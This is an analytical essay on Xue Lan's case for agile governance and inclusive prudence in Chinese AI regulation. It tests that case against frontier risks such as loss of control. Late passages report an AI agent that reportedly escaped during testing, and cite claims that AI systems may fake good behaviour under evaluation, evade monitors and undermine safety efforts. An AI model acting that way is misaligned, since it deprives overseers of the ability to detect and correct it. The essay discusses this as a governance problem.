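# Xue Lan and Tsinghua's case for agile governance and inclusive prudence in AI

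## Xue Lan, the expert committee and the 2019 principles

Agile governance (敏捷治理) is a way of governing a fast-changing technology. The government issues partial rules quickly, cooperates with the companies it regulates, uses light tools first and revises often. In China the idea is closely associated with inclusive prudence (包容审慎), a regulatory stance that tolerates new technologies and businesses while maintaining a safety baseline. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for governing artificial intelligence along these lines. The podcast Sinica, in *Agile Governance*, introduces him as one of the architects of the Chinese concept. He chairs the national expert committee that included agile governance in its eight principles for AI in June 2019.

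Agile governance depends on being able to correct mistakes. That is a fair assumption for problems like badly parked rental bikes, but a much less safe one for frontier risks, the severe and possibly irreversible harms that the most capable AI systems could cause. The hard question is whether agile governance can handle those risks too.

### Xue and his colleagues

Xue first trained as an engineer. Brookings, the Washington think tank where he is a nonresident senior fellow, lists a bachelor's degree from an institute of optics and fine mechanics in Changchun and two master's degrees from the State University of New York at Stony Brook. He received his doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991 and taught at George Washington University before returning to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. According to his official biography, Schwarzman College, Tsinghua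 University's *薛澜*, he helped lead the university's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, later as dean. He works on technology and innovation policy, global governance and crisis management, which is largely about how officials act before they have all the facts.

He now heads Schwarzman College, a graduate college at Tsinghua, and the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). He also sits on the academic committee of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), according to CISS, Tsinghua University's *XUE Lan*. He is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) still listed him in July 2026 as director of the expert committee. These posts give him a hearing in government, but his opinions are not government policy and he has no power to issue rules.

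Four other scholars are Xue's co-authors or colleagues. Zhao Jing co-wrote a 2019 article with him about agile governance and emerging industries. Jia Kai has written with him on AI governance. Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian are both vice deans of I-AIIG, and Xiao is also deputy director of CISS.

### The pacing problem

All of them start from the pacing problem, which is the lag between how fast a technology changes and how fast anyone can make rules for it. A Chinese court case over a car ride is an everyday example. Chen Chao, a driver in the city of Jinan, carried a passenger who had found him through a ride-hailing app. The city's passenger transport office had only its existing taxi rules to apply, so it fined him 20,000 yuan for running a taxi without a licence and confiscated his takings. In 2017 the appeal court agreed that Chen had broken the rules but threw out the penalty. The judges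 reasoned that when something new meets a social need, its harm has to be weighed against public feeling as well as against the law in force.

The legal scholar Liu Quan (刘权, 2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, an article on the legal logic of inclusive and prudent regulation, uses the case to show regulators' dilemma. If they stretch old rules to cover a new business, they may stifle it. If they leave the rules unenforced and a systemic risk breaks out, they take the blame for being lax. Some avoid this by rushing out documents of their own, but Liu argues that many of these have defects of procedure or substance and that they treat one symptom at a time. The last criticism is a problem for agile governance, which calls for quick and partial rules.

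In a *People's Daily* interview of July 2026, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) published in English, Xue said that governance tends to trail technology because making a law or a regulatory framework has to be a rigorous and cautious process. Societies once had decades, even a century, to absorb an invention, he said, but now one can arrive "like a tsunami". If he is right that good lawmaking is necessarily slow, telling legislators to hurry won't solve the problem, and some other kind of rule has to cover the gap.

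### Where agile governance came from

The word "agile" comes from programming. In 2001 a group of software developers published a manifesto for building programs in short rounds, using experience with each version to shape the next. The idea reached government through the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings. In 2015 the Forum's council on software and society called for agile governance principles. Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie, in *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, reproduce the call's four preferences: outcomes over rules, responding to change over following a plan, participation over control, and self-organization over centralization.

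The council's chair was Victoria Espinel, president of BSA, the software industry's trade association. Three years later she returned to the theme in *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?* (Broekaert and Espinel, 2018), which called for agile governance of technologies such as AI and blockchain. The industry that stood to be regulated therefore helped shape the idea from the start. This does not make the idea wrong, but it may help explain why it gives participation much more weight than control.

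In April 2018, the World Economic Forum's white paper *Agile Governance* defined the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and added that policymaking is no longer a matter for governments alone. Mergenthaler and colleagues quote a longer version that includes a continual readiness to learn from change and "end-user value", a phrase from software. Neither version specifies who decides when a company and a regulator disagree.

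Schaake and Witter, who co-chaired the Forum's council on agile governance, saw the danger. *How leaders can use 'agile governance' to drive tech and win trust* (2019) recommends agile methods as a complement to traditional regulation, on condition that everyone respects the role of government. It also reports that companies had misused regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision and lighter rules, as marketing tools.

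The term entered Chinese AI policy fourteen months after the white paper, as the title of the last of the 2019 Principles.

### Where inclusive prudence came from

Inclusive prudence has a separate and more domestic history, which Liu traces. In May 2016 the State Council told its departments to explore "prudent regulation" of internet businesses and the sharing economy. Officials could monitor a new business and let it grow if they could not yet tell how it would turn out, but they were to regulate strictly if the potential risk was large. The full phrase first appeared in January 2017, in a document from the State Council's General Office, and was later used in guidance on bike-sharing, online platforms and many other areas.

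Inclusive and prudent regulation became law with the Regulation on Optimizing the Business Environment, in force since 1 January 2020. Article 55 tells governments at all levels to apply it to new technologies, industries, business forms and business models. They are to write rules suited to the nature of each type and leave enough room for development. In March 2021 the 14th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2021 to 2025, repeated the instruction for new industries and business forms. The wording covers AI, but its drafters were dealing with ride-hailing, mobile payment and rental bikes.

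The Chinese word translated as "inclusive", *baorong*, here means tolerance. The English is misleading because it suggests bringing in people whom others have left out. Liu explains that the state gives a new business time to develop and room for trial and error. "Prudent" means that the government must still step in when the public risk calls for it, and in proportion to that risk. Some local authorities set a fixed term for this tolerance. In 2018, for instance, the market regulator of Jilin province gave new firms of this kind an observation period of one to two years.

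Liu describes a mixed record. Officials decided to watch WeChat, the messaging and payment app, before regulating it, and it flourished. They were just as patient with peer-to-peer lending, where websites matched small investors with borrowers. The first Chinese platform opened in 2007, the sector grew wildly, and in 2018 a wave of platform collapses cost investors dearly. Liu thinks officials showed too much tolerance and too little prudence on lending, but he adds that the right moment to step in was very hard to see at the time. That is worrying for anything more dangerous than lending, because a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may not get it until a disaster happens.

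Inclusive prudence concerns when a government should intervene and how much benefit of the doubt a new business deserves until then. Agile governance concerns how to make rules once the government has decided to have some. A regulator could adopt either without the other, for example by revising its rules every month while giving new businesses no leeway.

### The committee and its eight principles

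The 2019 Principles grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in 2017. That November the Ministry of Science and Technology held a meeting to launch the plan and set up two bodies. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* describes them as a Promotion Office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and an advisory committee of 27 people, most of them members of China's national academies of science or engineering. Xue was one of the 27.

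The expert committee on governance came later, and accounts differ slightly on who founded it and when. The committee's Chinese release, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), credits the Promotion Office. New America's *Translation* (2019) credits the ministry and, citing Xue, dates the founding to March 2019. Liu Yang's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February. The Promotion Office held its annual conference on 15 February, so both dates would fit if the committee was agreed on that month and formally started in March, but that is a guess.

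The committee had seven members. Five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two from companies: Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, a firm known for face recognition. The drafters collected suggestions online and consulted widely, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent in written recommendations. On 17 June 2019 they published eight principles:

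1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should narrow regional gaps and the digital divide, and avoid monopolies.
4. Respect for privacy: people keep the right to know and to choose, and can revoke consent.
5. Safety and controllability: systems should become more transparent, reliable and open to audit.
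6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and others answer for what they do with AI.
7. Open collaboration: disciplines, sectors and countries should work together.
8. Agile governance.

The eighth principle is a short paragraph that opens with a call for governors to respect the "natural laws" of AI development, in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). This amounts to a warning against forcing the technology into a shape that does not suit it. The principle then calls for them to promote innovative and orderly development while finding and resolving risks. The Chinese text includes the adverb *jishi* ("in good time") here, which the DigiChina version omits. The omission matters because timeliness is the clause's whole answer to the pacing problem.

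The agile governance clause then calls for continued upgrades to technical tools, better management and a more complete system of governance. It applies the principles to the entire life cycle of AI products and services, so a check at launch is not enough. The clause covers only part of what agile governance has come to mean, namely acting in time and revising. Cooperation appears in the seventh principle, and the document contains nothing about issuing partial rules or trying light tools first.

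The last sentence calls for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, and for judging them in advance, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. Unlike everything before it, this duty cannot be met by reacting quickly, because it concerns systems that did not yet exist. Three weeks earlier, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) had included a similar provision, which explicitly named artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as subjects for long-term research. Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of that document, was also on Xue's committee. The committee's text is vaguer about the technology and does not assign the work to anyone in particular.

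The phrase *baorong shenshen* (inclusive prudence) does not appear in the 2019 Principles. The third principle uses *baorong*, but in the social sense of including disadvantaged groups and poorer regions. An English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019), which *China Daily* carried on the day of release, says under the eighth heading that governance should be "adaptive and inclusive" and should engage many stakeholders. The Chinese paragraph says none of this. The English wording is very close to the World Economic Forum's 2018 definition of agile governance, and this similarity is the best sign in the documents that the committee took its eighth principle from there.

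Even so, the launch reflected the spirit of inclusive prudence. Li Renhan, a committee member from Shanghai University, said that regulation should steer AI in the right direction and "leave room for exploration and growth" (Zhang, 2019, *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*).

### What the Principles changed

The Principles are not binding. An advisory committee wrote them to set out what the parties to AI development should do, and they carry no penalties. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy documents, calls them "aspirational". China's later binding rules for AI, including the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, came from government departments with the power to enforce them.

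In June 2020, a year after the Principles were issued, Xue said in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020) that they had drawn wide public attention and recognition abroad, and that more AI companies had published internal management policies based on them. He was judging his own committee's work, and Dou's report names no company and gives no count. Publishing a policy also doesn't mean a company has changed its conduct. Xue seems to have known this, because in the same interview he raised a complaint about privacy, the fourth principle, saying that firms needed to collect less user data and protect the data they already held more strictly.

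## How agile governance is meant to work

Xue and Zhao Jing set out the method in *走向敏捷治理* ("Towards agile governance"), an article published in *Chinese Public Administration* in August 2019, two months after the 2019 Principles. They argued that agile governance differs from traditional regulation in the principles regulators follow, their relations with the companies they regulate, and the tools they use.

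Xue still divides the subject this way. At a public meeting on Capitol Hill in Washington on 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked him what China was doing to regulate the risks of AI. Xue's reply, transcribed in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), included three points on agile governance. He said that governments should act quickly and accept some gaps, that governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse", and that regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests". He presented these as a description of China's approach, but he has also long recommended them, and Chinese practice does not always match them.

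### Acting early and accepting gaps

Xue told Sinica in June 2026 that the usual process of gathering evidence, consulting experts and stakeholders, and following due process takes too long for AI. Regulators who want to be useful, he said, can't try to be comprehensive or accurate about everything. He thinks AI is a special case because its leading models change within months or even weeks, and because it affects every part of the economy, while biotechnology affects only certain sectors.

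In Washington, Xue granted that quick rules may have "some holes here and there", and said that governments can update them later. The approach depends heavily on those updates, and it works better if other laws cover the holes. Xue described China's sequence as "learning by doing", with principles first, then general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and then regulations for particular advances such as large language models. A company whose product falls into a gap in an AI regulation still has to obey the data laws. A country without such laws would take a bigger risk by regulating AI piece by piece.

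Liu, the legal scholar who traced the history of inclusive prudence, starts from the same uncertainty but gives nearly the opposite advice. If officials can't yet tell how a new business will develop, he thinks they should hold off making rules, watch it during an observation period, and step in at once if it crosses a safety line.

In one of Xue's own cases regulators may have acted too early, and in another they acted too late. In 2016 seven government departments required three permits for ride-hailing, one each for the platform, the driver and the car, and some local governments added conditions on drivers' education or household registration. The rules did not fit what passengers wanted, and large numbers of cars kept operating illegally. Regulators had copied the rules for taxis, a mistake they might have avoided by waiting. With face recognition, they waited too long. China had no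 dedicated rules until July 2021, when the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation for civil cases, followed a month later by the Personal Information Protection Law. By then companies and others had already collected huge numbers of faces, which people can't change the way they change a password. An early rule on consent would have been worth having, even if it was crude and had gaps.

### Ending the game of cat and mouse

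The case for cooperation rests mostly on regulators' lack of information. Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓, 2025) argues in *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance") that regulators understand complex, specific uses of AI far less well than the organisations and people involved in them. She also argues that people have much stronger incentives to develop the technology than officials have to govern it. If she is right, a regulator who treats companies as opponents will be both outnumbered and badly informed. Liu adds that digital violations are hard to find, so governments would do more good by spending some of their enforcement money on rewards for compliance.

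Ling and Ma (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, call this "partner-type" regulation. They contrast it with what they see as paternalistic control in the European Union and a night-watchman approach in the United States. They find partner-type regulation in Britain as well as China, which is some evidence that cooperation does not require a Chinese political system.

Cooperation can turn into capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Liu sees this danger in regulatory sandboxes, because officials and companies work so closely in them, and he wants independent third parties to evaluate the results. The danger extends to scholars. Xue's own institute wrote *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft proposal on global AI governance and China's approach to it, with the technology company Alibaba. Scholars have good reason to write with company staff, who know things they don't, but a scholar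 whose institute drafts policy with a large AI developer is not an outside check on cooperation between the state and such firms.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a different imbalance. In her model of Chinese regulation, which the HKU Bulletin (2022) summarises, firms are "pliant" and decisions come from the top of a hierarchy. Such firms are unlikely to capture the central government, though they may have more success with a local regulator or an expert committee. They also make poor partners, because a company that fears punishment has a reason to agree with officials and keep quiet about its problems. Zhu (2026), in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, identifies six groups of stakeholders in Chinese AI policy and finds that their interests conflict over generative AI. Zhu concludes that trust among them will determine whether the agile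 approach matures into a model worth following.

Jiang would go further than Xue and move much of AI governance out of government. She proposes many overlapping communities of organisations that follow shared rules, with technical means to check that members comply. Reputation and market pressure would give companies reasons to join. She still keeps a central role for public authority where AI causes serious problems of safety, ethics or values, because the worst offenders are unlikely to join voluntarily.

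### Matching the tool to the risk

The advice to "use light tools first" gives officials little practical guidance, which Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024) try to supply in *人工智能敏捷治理实践*. They argue that regulators who follow bureaucratic logic are naturally weak at coping with uncertainty and at overcoming tensions between institutions. Reformers have often turned to classification as a remedy, and they develop it into tiered and classified regulation, which matches the type and strictness of a rule to the kind of AI use and its level of risk.

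They compare how business and innovation develop in several fields of AI and review how other countries govern those fields. From this they derive the main dimensions for classifying risk and a matching "full-spectrum" policy toolbox. A regulator classifies an AI application by the features of its industry, then picks a combination of the policies listed for that category. This is a clever answer to the bureaucracy problem, because bureaucracies are good at looking up a category and applying the matching measures. Drawing up the categories is the hard part, and someone has to keep revising them as the technology changes.

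Zhang Hui, Zeng Xiong and Liu Peng (2023) give a simpler example of such matching in *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理*, where they sort AI risks by likelihood and severity. Two of the three have ties to I-AIIG, but the scheme is not Xue's.

| Likelihood | Severity | Response | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Govern as a priority | AI-assisted medicine |
| High | Lower | Govern promptly | Data collection without consent, as in face recognition |
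| Low | High | Govern in anticipation | Self-driving cars |
| Low | Low | Encourage voluntary action | Smart-home devices |

The three authors put face recognition in the second row, among harms they consider not very serious. Liu thinks it belongs in the top row because misuse of face data can endanger a person's privacy, safety and property for life, and possibly national security too. The disagreement matters because the category determines the response, and the likelihood and severity of harm from a new technology are partly guesses.

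The tools are becoming more familiar. China's central bank began a sandbox programme for financial technology in 2019, and five government departments announced one for car safety in 2022. According to Huang and Qin (2026), in *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究*, the outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan is the first to name sandboxes and "trigger-based" regulation for emerging industries. Huang and Qin would use sandboxes to contain the unknown risks of a technology's breakthrough period. Once the technology matures, they would control known risks with triggers, which bring regulators in when a set condition is met. The details are still unsettled for AI. Lü and colleagues (2026), in *静态到敏捷*, compared AI sandboxes in nine countries and found that they differ on basic matters such as legal authority and the limits on what they may allow.

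### How much to tolerate, and for how long

A regulator is meant to use inclusive prudence to decide how much to tolerate and agile governance to decide how to adjust as evidence comes in. Xue combined the two in a *People's Daily* article of 20 August 2026, written with Chen Ying of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Much of the article explains a speech by Xi Jinping, so it is closer to official policy than Xue's interviews are.

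Xue and Chen (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, keep the three parts of the 2019 article. They want regulators to issue rules promptly and keep improving them, to drop the "zero-sum mindset" towards companies, and to choose flexible tools according to the use and the risk. They also call for "policy reserves", apparently meaning measures that governments prepare before they need them, and endorse inclusive and prudent regulation. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that China's second AI safety framework likewise stresses both inclusive but prudent innovation and risk-based agile governance.

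Tolerant regulation can do harm when regulators don't adjust it. Officials in Nanjing supported long-term rental companies such as Danke, and the sector grew wildly until a major external shock brought on a collapse. A case study, *新兴业态包容性监管的生态变迁与体系创新*, credits inclusive regulation with helping the market develop, but attributes the failure to regulators who were slow to change their methods and coordinated poorly with one another.

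Xue and Chen believe that China has combined the two, citing regulators' prompt response to privacy leaks and excessive data collection. But the rules on face recognition came late, which makes that hard to accept as a general description.

Flexibility also creates legal problems. Liu points out that "inclusive and prudent regulation" is a vague legal concept, so two officials can treat the same violation quite differently. This leaves companies unsure what to expect and gives officials wide discretion over whether, when and how to act. Liu warns that officials may enforce the law selectively, in sudden campaigns, or to raise revenue. Officials who fear being blamed for laxity may also regulate too strictly.

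Besides the observation periods, Liu offers several remedies:

- **Open decisions.** Officials should hear from the people affected and publish an analysis of each proposed measure. They would define the aim, check that the measure serves it, choose the least restrictive of the equally effective options and ask whether the benefits justify the costs.
- **Supervised experiments.** Sandboxes let companies and regulators learn from mistakes on a small scale.
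- **Room for error.** Regulators should go easy on minor breaches and on officials who make honest mistakes. Published lists make this more predictable. Shanxi province, for instance, listed 81 market-regulation penalties that it would waive.
- **Outside review.** Other bodies should check whether rules are lawful and fair to competitors, and courts should review both the rules and their enforcement.

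These would remove much of the arbitrariness, but they take time. A regulator who ran the full analysis for every revision would recreate the slow process Xue wants to escape. A sensible compromise is to issue the first rule quickly and do the analysis while it is in force, with an expiry date so that officials can't forget about it. Companies would still be exposed to a bad rule for a while.

### A worked example: the Interim Measures

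In Washington, Xue cited the Interim Measures, China's rules for public-facing generative AI, as an example of a rule made in response to new technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took public comments for a month. Seven government bodies issued the final text in July, and it took effect on 15 August. This was very fast for binding rules, even though the process included public consultation.

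The draft was strict. It required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could promise. Providers would also have had to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, its provider would have had three months to retrain it or find another way to prevent a repeat. The draft also set its own fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

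The final text turned several of these guarantees into duties to make an effort. Providers must take effective measures to improve the quality of their training data and the accuracy and reliability of what their systems generate. They must still deal with illegal content promptly and correct the model. The final text dropped the three-month deadline and the separate fines, although regulators can still punish companies under existing laws and order them to suspend a service. It also expressly exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

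Article 3 commits the state to inclusive and prudent supervision of generative AI, and to tiered and classified supervision. Article 16 leaves the relevant departments to write the detailed rules for each class. As in Xue's first point, the government issued a general rule and left part of the content for later. The regulator also published demands that companies could not meet and then relaxed them after consultation, which fits his second and third points. A critic could call this successful lobbying, and the text alone doesn't show which description is right.

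Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The draft had applied these duties to every provider serving the public. The final text narrowed their scope on paper, but a general-purpose chatbot can easily still be covered. In practice, regulators have required such services to pass a review before launch, and have acted as partners to companies only afterwards. So the government was flexible about accuracy, training data and fines, but much less flexible about a product's influence on public opinion.

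### A harder case: the 2021 crackdown

The campaign against China's internet companies is a harder test of the idea. It began in late 2020, when regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, soon after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. Webster distinguishes three kinds of action from 2021 onwards. Long-planned laws on data security and personal information came into force. The authorities took "seemingly punitive" measures against companies such as Ant and the ride-hailing firm Didi, which had appeared to question or defy central authority. They also restricted whole industries, including online education.

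There is a case for the regulators. Li (2022), in *The Evolution of China's Regulatory Regime*, argues that Ant escaped the appropriate regulation by presenting itself as a technology company while offering financial services. According to Li, officials had discussed the new financial rules for at least a year or two before Ma's speech, so the rules are hard to dismiss as revenge. The newsletter Pekingnology, in the title of *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group*, judged the central bank's published explanation for summoning Ant "too technical to be persecution". But the first reason in that explanation was that Communist Party leaders had called for stronger action against monopolies and the "disorderly" expansion of capital.

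Observers also disagree about how much damage the campaign did. An analyst writing for DigiChina rejects the phrase "tech crackdown" because robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology went almost untouched and venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. Angela Huyue Zhang, in Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, sees few if any good results. She thinks the campaign entrenched the dominant companies it was supposed to restrain and badly undermined investor confidence. Both could be right if investors moved their money from internet platforms to favoured sectors, or if confidence fell only after the record year.

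By Xue's standards, the campaign did poorly. Regulators let problems build up for years and then acted all at once, and their sudden punishment of individual firms was a harsh form of the cat-and-mouse game. In one sense, though, the campaign was extremely agile. Zhang told the HKU Bulletin that the Chinese system produces outcomes that "favour agility over stability". She compared the pattern to the Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan, where local officials largely ignored doctors' warnings before the central government responded rapidly and forcefully. Xue uses agility to mean a series of small, early corrections, while Zhang describes long neglect followed by one large correction. A government that can move very fast may be more tempted to delay acting.

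Defenders of the campaign could appeal to Xue's exception for clear danger to public interests. The exception plausibly covers Ant, because lightly regulated finance had just done great harm in peer-to-peer lending. The case for online education is weaker, since the rules forced a whole sector to become non-profit. There is no agreed test for when the exception applies. Liu's requirement to choose the least restrictive measure that works would provide one if someone other than the regulator could enforce it.

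## The argument that agile governance suits frontier risks

Officials could see the damage from China's campaign against its internet companies and, to some extent, repair it. They may not be able to do the same with harm from frontier AI. Xue's reasons for agile governance apply to AI in general, and whether they cover its gravest dangers depends on a premise he doesn't state.

### The argument in steps

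At the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024, Xue listed five challenges for anyone trying to govern AI. According to the forum's newsletter, they were:

- **Pacing.** This is the problem from which his case for agile governance starts.
- **Mutual ignorance.** Companies don't know what worries the government most, and the government doesn't know what risks the technology may bring.
- **Unequal costs.** Misusing AI is cheap, and guarding against misuse is expensive.
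- **Fragmented global governance.** Many international bodies, professional organisations and companies want a say. None outranks the others, and their roles overlap or even conflict.
- **Geopolitics.** China and the United States are fierce rivals in technology.

Agile governance was one of five remedies he proposed, along with more safety research, self-regulation by companies, stronger global governance, and cooperation between China and the United States. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), which quotes him at more length, reports that he cited civil aviation and nuclear power as models of self-regulation.

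Put in steps, the case for using agile governance on frontier risks runs like this:

1. AI advances faster than governments can write complete rules.
2. Neither officials nor companies know enough to write good rules alone.
3. Preventing every misuse would cost too much, so regulators have to choose where to act and how firmly.
4. No global body can act for everyone, so national governments have to start without one.
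5. A partial rule that comes early and improves with use therefore does more good than a complete rule that comes late.
6. Gaps in the early rule will show up, and officials can close them before anything irreparable happens.
7. Governments should therefore use agile governance for AI, including its frontier risks.

The first four steps draw on Xue's list, and the fifth is close to his advice in Washington to act quickly and update later. He doesn't state the sixth, but the argument fails without it.

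Some of the earlier steps are also weaker for frontier risks than for everyday ones. Officials and companies have good reason to talk when each knows something the other doesn't, but talking helps less when nobody has the answer. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* paper that Xue co-signed, warns that new capabilities can appear without anyone programming them, and that developers often discover them only after release.

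Xue made a stronger claim about costs in 2024 than the argument needs. In Geopolitechs' translation, he said that the cost of preventing misuse was "far exceeding the potential harm it might cause". This may be true of minor abuses, but applied to an engineered pandemic it would be an argument against any prevention. The *Science* paper, published two months later, takes the opposite view of extreme risks: "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". The most charitable reading is that Xue had everyday misuse in mind at the forum.

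### Three classes of risk

In the July 2026 *People's Daily* interview, translated by Pekingnology, Xue sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, meaning AI's impact on different parts of society. He called loss of control "the most concerning". He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, while systemic risk was only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

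Six months earlier, he gave a milder list of risks at a forum in Shenzhen. Zhou (2026) reported in *Experts call for better governance to deal with AI risks* that he named misuse, systemic social problems and technical flaws such as hallucination, where an AI system makes things up. But he had already raised loss of control in April 2024, when he asked whether artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could one day become uncontrollable and threaten human survival. He recalled that some technical experts had thought it too early to discuss governance in 2020, and said that ChatGPT had changed the situation.

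Agile governance suits some of these risks better than others. Effects on jobs and incomes build up over years, and a government that misjudges them can usually adjust. Misuse ranges from fraud, which happens every day, to biological weapons, where a single use could be catastrophic. Loss of control, the danger that worries Xue most, is the worst fit, because people who have lost control of a system may be unable to correct their mistake.

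### The method applied to AI agents

Xue gave a fairly detailed example of his approach in a speech at the China Development Forum on 23 March 2026. He was discussing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of just answering questions. An agent tool called OpenClaw was spreading rapidly at the time. Users can add "skills" to it for particular tasks. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026), Xue cited an evaluation of 3,984 skills in which researchers found security problems in 36.8 per cent. The figure doesn't show how many of the problems were serious.

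He asked for three shifts in how regulators think:

- **From content security to behavioural security.** A chatbot can produce a harmful text, but an agent can also take a harmful action, so regulators have to look at what it does.
- **From static control to dynamic boundary management.** The limits on an agent would presumably change with its task and circumstances.
- **From preventing single risks to trustworthy interaction.** Agents deal with people, software and other agents, and trouble can arise between parts that are each safe enough alone.

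His technical measures include restricting an agent's permissions, monitoring it throughout a task and running it in a protected computing environment. People should be able to verify and trace what an agent does, and intervene. For regulation, he wants clear rules on what users authorise and what platforms are responsible for, within a tiered, inclusive and prudent system.

Insecure skills are well suited to agile governance. Researchers could find and count the faults, and a platform can remove a bad skill or require a repair. Next month's check will show whether the rule worked. An agent that evaded its monitors would be much harder to govern this way, because intervening requires noticing a problem and still being able to stop it.

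On the same panel, the Nobel laureate economist Christopher Pissarides warned against overregulation but also said that delay could easily lead to irreversible damage. He wanted high-risk applications to pass stress tests and pilot trials in a controlled environment before regulators approved their release, and he would exempt low-risk ones. Xue's tiers could accommodate this, but a top tier that requires permission before release would not be tolerant in the usual sense of inclusive prudence, and it would not start with light tools.

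### When learning by doing works

To learn by doing, a regulator needs failures that are visible and survivable. A simple example shows why, using illustrative numbers throughout.

Suppose that criminals use cloned voices to commit 100 frauds a month. A complete rule would stop 90 per cent of them but take 18 months to write. A partial rule would take 3 months and stop half. Officials would then study the frauds that still succeeded and revise the rule to stop 70 per cent after month 9 and 90 per cent after month 18.

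Suppose that, instead of frauds, the harm is one irreversible event, such as a permanent loss of control over a powerful AI system. Suppose also that this event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each month without a rule, and that the rules reduce this chance in the same proportions.

| Policy | Frauds in 24 months | Chance of the irreversible event in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rule after 18 months | 1,860 | 17% |
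| Partial rule after 3 months, revised as above | 930 | 9% |
| Partial rule after 3 months, never revised | 1,350 | 13% |
| Partial rule that misses the danger, and nobody notices | Not plausible | 21% |
| Ban after 3 months until developers show safety | 300 | 3% |

Xue is clearly right in the case of fraud, where the revised partial rule halves the number of victims. Even an unrevised partial rule does better than the complete rule for about three years.

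Critics of agile governance should concede that speed also helps with the irreversible event. If the danger is already present, 18 months is a long time to go without any rule. But the 9 per cent figure depends on officials improving the rule on the same schedule as before. They can study dozens of new fraud cases every month, but they have no cases of the irreversible event until it is too late, so the improvements have to come from tests, research or foresight. If the early, partial rule does not cover the danger, it achieves nothing and may lead officials to believe they have dealt with the problem.

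The ban in the last row is idealised, since it works perfectly and the table omits the benefits people would lose during it. Still, the row shows that the choice between a rule after 3 months and a rule after 18 is too narrow. For a harm that can happen only once, a government also has to consider forbidding the dangerous step until someone shows that it is safe.

A defender of learning by doing could answer that smaller failures will come first. Xiao Qian wrote in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026 that an OpenAI agent had reportedly escaped during testing into an environment of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People contained it with the help of an open Chinese model. If that account is right, regulators can learn from this kind of visible, survivable failure. According to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), scientists who signed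 the declaration that year similarly wanted governments to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks as a warning about biological misuse and loss of control.

A country could learn even from some AI catastrophes. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. A catastrophe on that scale would be terrible, but the country would survive and could rewrite its rules.

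But regulators can't count on near misses to warn them if AI systems might conceal those near misses. Bengio and colleagues think that advanced systems might fake good behavior while being evaluated. Scientists at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which Xue attended, said that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts.

### The comparison with the car

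Xue often uses the history of other technologies to explain AI. In a speech at Tsinghua, which appears in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he compared today's large language models to the engines of early cars to argue that a technology changes society only once people have built roads, institutions and habits around it.

He said that for a decade or two after Karl Benz built his first car, cars were mostly status symbols for a few wealthy people. From about 1910 to 1945, they became part of ordinary life. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, governments built roads, and petrol stations, loans and insurance followed. Driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws also emerged in this period, because road transport could not last if drivers lacked skills and accidents happened constantly.

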